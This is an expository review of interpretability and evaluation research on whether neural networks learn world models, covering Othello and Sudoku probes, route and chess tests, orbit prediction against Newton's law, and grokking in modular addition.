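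To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. A network trained on the remaining games still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data, so it had not simply memorised games.

Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty did poorly. They misclassified at least 20% of the squares, compared with 27% for probes on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error of about 25% on an untrained network, so its low error on the trained network must be due mostly to what that network had learned.

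Li and colleagues then adjusted the network's activity until the probe decoded a different colour for one disc, and let the computation continue. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the change. On boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible boards provide the strongest evidence, because the network could not have learned which moves go with them from any training game.

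Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is convenient because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Linear probes for "own", "opponent's" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

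Converting one set of labels into the other requires knowing whose turn it is and taking an exclusive or. A disc is black if it is the mover's own and Black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and White is to move. No weighted sum of those two facts can compute its colour. With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's colour by adding a single direction to the activity at each layer, after which the predictions had an average of 0.10 errors.

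Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' representations to the board without supervision, so the original result is less likely to be peculiar to one network.

Even the original network didn't always compute the complete board before finding legal moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. But changing the represented board still changed the predictions in late positions, with about 0.11 errors on average. They suggest that the network also has a simpler way of finding legal moves when few squares remain empty.

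### Rows, columns and boxes

The Othello probes initially failed because researchers described the board differently from how the network represented it. Something similar happens in Sudoku, where each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer network on the steps of a solving program, and it then solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Linear probes for the digit in each cell, which is how a person would probably describe the grid, were right only about 80% of the time. Probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers for all 243 combinations.

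Those are the facts the rules use. To decide whether a 5 can go in an empty cell, a solver needs to know whether the cell's row, column or box already has a 5, but not which cell that 5 is in.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the network used these facts by altering its activity just before it placed a digit, so that the digit appeared to be in the cell's row, column and box already. At most layers, the network's top prediction changed in about 99% of 300 positions. After changes at two middle layers, the new prediction was a legal placement 73% to 76% of the time, which suggests that the changes shifted the network to another sensible prediction rather than just disrupting it.

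By the strict definition, however, this world model is not learned. Each clue names a cell and a digit, so whether row 4 contains a 5 is a linear function of the input, the sum of the nine possible clues that put a 5 there. (The Othello board is not a linear function of its input, because discs change colour after players place them.) The Sudoku network selected information already in its input, making the facts that the rules depend on easy to read and the contents of individual cells harder to read. Kniazev and Fijalkow also point out that they studied one architecture and one type of puzzle, and that their evidence that the network uses these facts comes from one way of altering its activity.

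### Do two routes to the same place count as the same?

Probing needs access to a network's activity and a good guess about which picture to look for. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised a test that needs neither, although it does need the true rules. If two sequences lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations must be legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation must be legal after one and not the other. (This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, when the description of the states contains no duplicates.)

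The difference may take many steps to appear, so a high rate of legal next moves proves little. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 7 columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A model that chooses columns at random represents nothing about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of states.

Their test therefore uses whole continuations. A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, set at 1% for the main results. The compression score is the share of cases in which the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that reach the same state. To measure distinction, the test takes two sequences that reach different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations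 that the model also allows after only that sequence.

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to directions through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. The state was the current intersection and the destination.

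All three models did very well on older tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. The models did worse on the same-state test and when given detours. To create detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a route to the destination.

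| Training routes | Probe finds location | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest training routes were about 40 steps long on average. At that length, replacing 1% of turns would affect roughly a third of routes, and about 30% of all routes became invalid. A single unexpected turn was therefore probably enough to make most of the affected routes invalid.

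Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes of the model trained on random walks. Some streets ran in directions that contradicted their compass labels, and some passed over other streets. They then inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional slips in using an accurate map.

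The detour results are harder to interpret. The model trained on random walks failed to match half the pairs of routes to the same state, yet it handled detours almost perfectly, so a model with an incoherent map can still be robust to detours. Random walks also contain many pointless turns, so detours resemble that model's training data, whereas shortest routes never include detours. The model's robustness could come from training on such turns or from a better map, and comparing three models can't separate these explanations.

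The same pattern appeared in Othello. A network trained on random games scored well on both compression and distinction and played almost perfectly despite detours. Another, trained on championship games, scored poorly on both and failed as soon as detours began. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined how three people were seated. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it allowed the same further statements after each set only 21% of the time.

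### Searching for a game that breaks the model

The same-state test's threshold is a weakness, because a model trained on good play gives a low probability both to illegal moves and to legal moves that are merely bad, and a threshold may treat the two alike. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid choosing a threshold by looking only at a model's preferred move. They call a model sound if that move is legal after every legal sequence, so one counterexample shows that a model is unsound.

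Researchers trained 24 chess networks and tested each against an adversary that played White. The adversary always chose the legal move that maximised the probability the network gave to an illegal reply. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. But none of the 24 was sound, meaning that each could be led to make an illegal move. A network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its 1,000 games against the adversary.

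A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust. The adversary succeeded in under 40% of games that began with moves from the network's training data, but in 86% when Balogh and Jelasity started from positions reached by 60 random moves. The network seemed robust partly because the first set of games stayed close to the kinds of positions that people reach.

The chess networks also show how a probe can read information that a network doesn't use. Balogh and Jelasity trained linear probes to read the board and built another adversary designed to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. This adversary was fairly weak, and against some networks it did worse than a control in which the network also chose White's moves, with any illegal ones corrected.

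Even when a network trained on one of the three largest datasets was forced into an illegal move, the move was legal on the board read by the probe in only 2% to 19% of cases. In the rest, the probe had read enough of the board to rule the move out, but the network still chose it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board that a probe reads has no causal role in the predictions. However, their probes read only the last layer. A network could use a representation of the board in its middle layers, where the Othello interventions began, and retain only an unused copy in the last layer.

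### What perfect behaviour leaves open

Suppose a chess model made only legal moves against every adversary and treated all move sequences that lead to the same position alike. A table listing the legal continuations of every possible sequence would do as well without representing the position. Behaviour can therefore show that a system lacks a complete and correct world model, but showing that it has one also requires some limit on what the system could have stored.

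In practice, a network often can't store every case. A table of tic-tac-toe games is small, but one for Othello would be too large for any network to hold, and the network trained without C5 openings gave legal moves in games that weren't in its training data. It must have compressed its data somehow, though a large collection of heuristics would also compress it. Some theorems about agents state conditions under which broad competence requires a world model.

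These tests also stay close to the setting the models were trained in. The detours ran through the same Manhattan streets, and the altered Othello boards had the same 64 squares and rules. A network could pass every test and still be unable to use its representation of the state for a different task. The inductive bias probe checks for this by fine-tuning a model on many small datasets and testing whether it extrapolates according to the state.

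## Does learning to predict orbits teach a network Newton's laws?

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws both predict where a planet will be, but Newton's laws also give the force on the planet and apply to other objects, such as a cannonball. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict orbits had learned Newton's laws. The study of routes through Manhattan, which Vafa also led, evaluated a trained model by the answers it already gave. The newer test, called the inductive bias probe, examines how the model learns something new. Although it is called a probe, it does not read the network's internal activity.

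### Why look at how a network extrapolates?

A small dataset doesn't determine the answers for most inputs. Suppose a learner has seen the labels, each 0 or 1, for some inputs and must guess the rest. If every possible labelling is equally likely, each unseen label is as likely to be 0 as 1 whatever the learner has seen, so every learner averages 50% accuracy on the unseen inputs. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. A learner can beat 50% on average only if some labellings are more likely than others and its inductive bias favours the more likely ones.

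A world model limits which labellings are possible. For example, if a label depends only on the position of an Othello board, two sequences of moves that lead to the same position must have the same label. A network that learns in terms of positions should therefore be able to predict the label of one sequence after seeing the label of the other.

To test for this, Vafa and colleagues give every state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on 100 inputs labelled by state and record its predictions for other inputs. They do this 100 times, each time starting from the pretrained network with new random labels. They then check whether the predictions are related to one another as the states require. They don't score accuracy, because the examples may not cover every state, and either label for a missing state is consistent with the world model.

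Let $\phi(x)$ be the state of input $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction for $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction:

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\left[\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \mid \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\right].$$

The inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB) is the probability that two inputs in different states get different predictions:

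$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\left[\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \mid \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\right].$$

Suppose there are two states, A and B, with two inputs in each. Each state is labeled 0 or 1, so there are four possible labelings. One learner always predicts the label of the input's state. Another does the same, except that when A is 0 and B is 1, it predicts 1 for one of A's inputs. The table shows how many pairs of inputs get the same prediction.

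| Labels of A and B | Follows state: same-state pairs | Follows state: different-state pairs | One slip: same-state pairs | One slip: different-state pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Total | 8 of 8 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 8 | 10 of 16 |

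The learner that follows state has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 1 − 8/16 = 0.5. Its D-IB can't be higher, because half of the labellings give A and B the same label. The single slip lowers R-IB to 7/8 and D-IB to 1 − 10/16 = 3/8.

R-IB and D-IB are both needed. A learner that answers 0 to everything has a perfect R-IB of 1, but its D-IB is 0. A learner that tosses a coin for each input averages 0.5 on both, so it has the same D-IB as the learner that follows state.

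The published scores use a different scale, which the paper describes inconsistently. In the caption of the results table, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In the appendix, 0 is perfect and 1 is random guessing, yet larger values are also said to mean a stronger bias towards the state. Neither includes a formula. The caption agrees with the rest of the paper, and the simplest conversion that fits it is 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB. On that scale, the learner that follows state would score 1 on both measures, the learner with one slip would score 0.75 on both, and the coin-tosser would score 0 on R-IB and 1 on D-IB. A D-IB near 1 would therefore be evidence that a learner follows state only if its R-IB were also high.

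### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a planet's position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on the resulting 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule predicting that each planet stays where it was.

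The state here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Since the outputs are now numbers, two predictions can be close without being equal, and the probe measures

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\left(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\right)^2\right],$$

which is highest, at 0, when the two predictions always coincide. Vafa and colleagues compared this with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the state itself. After fine-tuning on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state, the transformer was far from matching the oracle. Its predictions could be close together for orbits whose states had little in common, and far apart for orbits in nearly the same state.

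They also asked the network for something more specific, the force between a planet and its star. Its strength is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

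In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. The search returned five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three didn't contain the distance. When a simple learner with access to the true state made the predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

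Vafa and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, the samples are random draws from one test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so its rule can't have changed from one sample to the next. The formula that happened to fit the predictions best did change. The predictions follow no simple law, but that isn't evidence that the network switches between several laws.

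A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the network couldn't have inferred that mass from positions. To deal with this, Vafa and colleagues included the force at two points of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which leaves only the distance to vary. They also pretrained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion does reveal the masses. Symbolic regression then gave $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong. The experiment shows that pretraining didn't lead to Newton's law, but it doesn't show whether pretraining helped at all, because they compared the network's forces with an oracle's and not with those of a network trained from scratch.

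Knowing Newton's law from textbooks may not be enough either. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions from each of five orbits. For ten positions per orbit, they also gave the strength of the force, but labelled it only "outcome". Most of the models' predictions for the remaining positions were poor. Their training text surely included Newton's law, so their failure resembles that of the students who remembered the fortress story but didn't think to use it. The researchers never told the models that the outcome was a force, so the test can't show whether they failed to recognise the law or failed to apply it.

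### Positions on a line and discs on a board

Vafa and colleagues tried the probe on two simpler worlds. In one, a walker on a line of up to five positions steps left or right or stays put, and can't go past the ends. The input is the list of steps, and the state is the walker's position. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next step. Four of them (an RNN, an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2) process a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, while the fifth, a transformer, has direct access to the whole sequence so far.

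With five positions, the step each network rated most likely was always legal, but on the published scale R-IB ranged from 0.48 for the transformer to 0.78 for the LSTM, and D-IB from 0.68 to 0.92 for the same two networks. Scores were higher on shorter lines. The transformer's low scores may have to do with its access to the whole sequence, which lets it compute just what the next prediction requires at each step, whereas a network that carries a summary forward has to keep track of the position.

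The other world was Othello. In randomly chosen games, two lists of moves that reach the same board are almost always reorderings of each other, so a network could seem to follow the board by registering only which squares the players had used. To remove this shortcut, Vafa and colleagues chose one board that players can reach in many ways and used only the 210 ten-move openings that lead to it, along with the shorter beginnings of those openings. The probe therefore covers only the first ten moves of a game.

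The next table gives the Othello scores. The value before each arrow is for a network that started from random parameters, and the value after it is for a pretrained network. The last column gives accuracy on a new task, predicting whether the board has more black or white discs.

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on the majority colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
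| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

The pretrained networks' top predicted moves were legal more than 99% of the time, but none of the networks scored close to 1 on both probe scores. Pretraining raised R-IB in four of the five networks and lowered D-IB in all five, so most of the networks became more likely to give two inputs the same label whether or not the boards matched. By these scores, the pretrained transformer tracks the board less well than a transformer without pretraining.

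Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped boards by their legal next moves, since that is all the original training rewarded. To check, they computed D-IB separately for different boards that allow the same moves and for boards that allow different moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second. All five networks showed a gap in this direction in both Othello and the walking task. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often misplaced discs but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

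That supports the idea that the networks tend to group boards by legal moves, but they don't do so strictly. A network that grouped boards purely by legal moves would always give the same label to boards that allow the same moves, so its D-IB for those boards would be 0. The five networks scored between 0.46 and 0.55.

These results can be reconciled with the earlier Othello studies, in which probes read the board almost perfectly and changing the represented board changed the predicted moves. A network can represent the board and also retain the order of the moves. If fine-tuning then picks up on the order, the network can give different labels to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, which lowers R-IB. So R-IB measures whether the network relies mainly on the board when it learns something new. Because the labels are random, D-IB penalises a network for giving similar labels to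 boards that differ by a disc or two, although doing so is often a sensible way to extrapolate.

The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the network gets. As the number of examples increased from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85 and its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. With more data, it separated more pairs of inputs, including pairs with the same board.

### Do better scores go with better transfer?

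Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on two questions besides the majority colour: whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, and how black stands on the edge squares. Both answers depend only on the board. Pretraining improved accuracy in all 15 comparisons (five networks and three questions), sometimes by a lot, so learning to predict moves did teach the networks something useful for judging boards.

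Vafa and colleagues combined the two probe scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). Networks with a higher ratio transferred worse, although the paper reports that networks with better probe scores transferred better. The paper gives the ratio's correlation with accuracy on the three questions as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but these correlations are "unsigned", meaning that they omit whether the relation is positive or negative. Recalculating them from the paper's own tables gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96.

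Much of this comes from the RNN with random parameters. Its D-IB of 0.99 gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network's ratio exceeds 5. Tossing coins would produce roughly the same combination of a D-IB that high and an R-IB of 0.23. Without that network, the correlations are still negative, between −0.43 and −0.55. R-IB alone does correlate positively with accuracy, at 0.53 to 0.77. But pretraining tended to raise both R-IB and accuracy, and with only ten networks, half of them untrained, the correlation may reflect little more than the effect of pretraining. The transformer is the clearest counterexample to the reported link, since pretraining made its probe scores worse but raised its accuracy on the majority colour by about 20 points.

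### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued that the orbit network had failed because of how Vafa and colleagues built and trained it. Researchers had already recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data in 2023, but their network had his laws of motion built in. Liu and colleagues looked for weaker assumptions that would be enough.

Liu and colleagues first looked at how the network represents tokens, each of which stands for a bin of coordinates. Before training, the representations of neighbouring bins are no more related than those of distant bins, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate from its token's representation with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four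 blurred clusters. Liu and colleagues reasoned that without an accurate map, a network can't compute distances or any force that depends on them.

This diagnosis is plausible but unproven. The same network predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, so it must have handled fine differences in position somehow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store the map in a form that a linear probe can't read.

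To study how such maps form, they trained small networks on waves in one dimension, with $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens. The error of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Making the representations larger helped only up to a small size.

The network can instead take the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when a network takes its own predictions as input, sometimes until the planet falls into the star or flies off to infinity. They added random noise to the input positions during training so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks using plain numbers beat those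 using tokens at every dataset size they tried.

Forces still didn't appear clearly until Liu and colleagues changed how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, the probe recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. They call the 100-position network Keplerian and the two-position network Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because fitting a curve to many points averages out their noise.

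Newtonian mechanics explains why two positions favour the force. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, and the interval $\Delta t$ between steps is short, then

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $M$ is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network that sees only $\vec r_t$ and $\vec r_{t-1}$ has to compute something close to that last term to get the next position right. The task therefore almost supplies the force, and a representation of it is less surprising than one that appears when the task could be solved without it.

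The equation also shows a limit of the two-position design. Liu and colleagues set $GM$ to 1 in every simulation, so the force depended on position alone, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the star's mass tenfold. Two positions are consistent with any value of $GM$, and each value leads to a different next position, so the Newtonian network couldn't adjust to a heavier star without more training. Similarly, the system that stored the number 4.9 had no value of $g$ to replace on the Moon. The network with 100 positions at least receives the information it would need to infer the mass.

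*NewtPhys* (2026) gives another example of the problems caused by training on a single strength of gravity. Small decoders learned to estimate gravity from the representations of ten image networks, whose parameters stayed fixed, using videos in which gravity always had Earth's strength. In videos where gravity ranged from about a tenth of Earth's strength to about twice it, the decoders still found its direction, but their estimates of its strength became much worse.

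Liu and colleagues suggest that a Newtonian network would generalise to situations far outside its training data and a Keplerian one would not, but they present this as speculation. Their evidence comes only from probes. They didn't intervene on the represented force, change the law of gravity or fine-tune the network on a new task. Applying the inductive bias probe to the two-position network would show whether the network uses the force, which a probe can read with an $R^2$ of 0.999, when it learns new tasks.

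### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

In another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and argued that the test's fine-tuning had erased physics the network already contained. They froze the pretrained network, trained a linear probe to predict the force, and tested it on orbits with new physical parameters. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the correlation was 0.05. For Jupiter it was about −0.9, as if the Sun pushed the planet away.

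Fine-tuning changed mainly the later layers, where speed and distance became harder to decode but mass did not. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, which did not require the network to keep a general account of gravity because the star always had the same mass.

But their comparison changes both the method and the training data. They trained the frozen probe on 10,000 trajectories like those in the pretraining data, and fine-tuned the network on a much narrower set. A probe trained on the narrow set might also do badly, and a network fine-tuned on the broad set might do well. One of their own controls suggests this. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, the correlation was still only 0.65, so overwriting the earlier layers can't explain that drop.

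The recovered physics is also rough. The probe's average error was about 25%, and its correlation with the true force fell to about 0.4 for Venus. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output was $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover sine term. Another candidate was $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, which makes the force grow with distance. So the network's representation contains a good deal of information about the force, but it does not amount to Newton's law.

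Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network learned in pretraining. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to simulate an exploding star but did it badly. Probes on the frozen networks could barely recover the energy of the gas (a correlation of about 0.2 at best). Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. The improvement came from the fine-tuning data, but anyone who saw only the final score would have attributed it to pretraining.

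But if fine-tuning a network on a narrow task immediately erases its information about force, that information is of little use for learning the task that way, and the result still counts as a failure of transfer. A developer could instead freeze the network and train a small readout. Internò and colleagues did this, but they needed 10,000 labelled trajectories. Vafa and colleagues gave their network the forces at 1% of the points in one solar system, which is enough to predict the rest for a learner that already has the right state.

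## Can one system hold shallow and deep understanding at once?

The orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly but gave wrong forces after fine-tuning. Researchers have studied whether a network can hold both a shallow and a deep solution to the same problem by using a much simpler task, where they can work out almost everything the network does.

### Memorising first, generalising later

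The task is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 5 is 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them.

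The model soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz, it was discovered because a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday.

### Addition as rotation

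Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It records the position as a cosine and a sine. For two numbers, it then computes

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb),$$

which is the position after turning through both angles. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score

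$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right remainder. A full turn leaves a position unchanged, so the network doesn't need a separate step for the division.

On the clock, with $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 5 is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The formulas give a cosine of −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which is the position at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

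The answer 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 score almost as high, at 0.87. On a second circle with $k = 5$, where each hour is 150 degrees, 3 still scores 1 but 2 and 4 score −0.87. The scores from the two circles add up to 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. With 113 numbers, the highest-scoring wrong answers on a single circle would score 0.998, so the network needs several circles. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

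They confirmed this by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five raised the error considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The rest of what the network computed was therefore slightly harmful.

Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that grokking usually comes with a fall in description length, the number of bits needed to state what a network has learned. A rough count shows why. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits, so a table of the 3,830 or so training answers takes about 26,000 bits. Listing five frequencies takes fewer than 30 bits, plus the fixed cost of stating the formulas. (This is the length of an ideal description. The network has the same number of weights before and after.)

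### Two solutions in one network

The rotation method developed gradually rather than appearing suddenly when the test score rose. To track its development throughout training, Nanda and colleagues measured the error when they kept only the five frequencies in the output, and the error on the training sums when they removed those frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised and did not use the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing them hurt its performance more and more, even on sums it had already memorised, so it was coming to rely on rotation for those too. Its test error barely changed during this period. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised solution faded and the test error dropped sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to "noise" from the memorised answers, which interfered with the general algorithm until the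 memorised solution faded.

So for thousands of passes, the network contained both a shallow solution and a growing deep one, and neither its training score nor its test score showed this. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found a similar hidden improvement in several tasks and two architectures. They measured how easily a simple classifier could separate a network's representations of inputs with different answers. On test inputs, 5% to 50% of the total improvement came before test accuracy began to rise.

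The memorised solution fades largely because of weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. Both solutions fit the training sums, but rotation needs smaller weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes three stages, with weight decay removing the unneeded frequencies. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or some other pressure towards simplicity. However, Chou and colleagues cite a network that grokked modular addition without weight decay while its weights grew, so the preference for small weights can't be the whole explanation.

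A network can also hold more than one general solution. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work that found that some networks learned another algorithm for modular addition, nicknamed "pizza", and that a single network could hold several algorithms in parallel.

### Does a grokked network transfer better?

Chou and colleagues tested whether networks trained on addition could help with subtraction. They froze each network up to its last layer and trained a probe on 60% of 6,328 subtraction problems. On the remaining problems, probes on grokked networks were more accurate late in training than probes on networks that had not grokked. The same was true when networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects were tested on reversing one rearrangement before combining them.

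But the networks that "had not grokked" had also learned addition, so this was not a comparison between deep and shallow solutions. Chou and colleagues had changed these networks' training so that they generalised without the long delay. The changes included the scale of the output layer, the learning rate and, in one of the two architectures, the amount of training data. Any of these could have affected transfer. Chou and colleagues call the findings preliminary and leave the cause open.

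The rotation method suggests one possible cause. For subtraction, the cosine is

$$\cos(w(a-b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) + \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

These are the same two products as in addition, with a plus sign in place of the minus. If a network's last hidden layer still carries the products separately, the probe can recombine them. If the layer carries only the sum, the probe can't subtract, because 5 + 3 and 6 + 2 have the same sum but different differences. A network could therefore solve addition perfectly while discarding the information needed for subtraction.

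Parts of a grokked network can also help another network learn the same task. In *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), a large network generalised without the usual delay when it started with the number representations of a small grokked network. *Beyond Embedding Transfer* (2026) found that in two-layer networks, transferring internal layers as well made generalisation begin about eight times sooner, but that transfer collapsed without the number representations.

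Stronger evidence against broad transfer comes from a task that combines facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, along with questions that required two of the facts. To answer "When was Barack's wife born?", for example, a network has to identify the wife as Michelle, then find Michelle's date of birth. After long training, the networks also answered two-step questions about facts they had seen only individually. Internally, they recovered the intermediate entity ("Michelle") before the answer.

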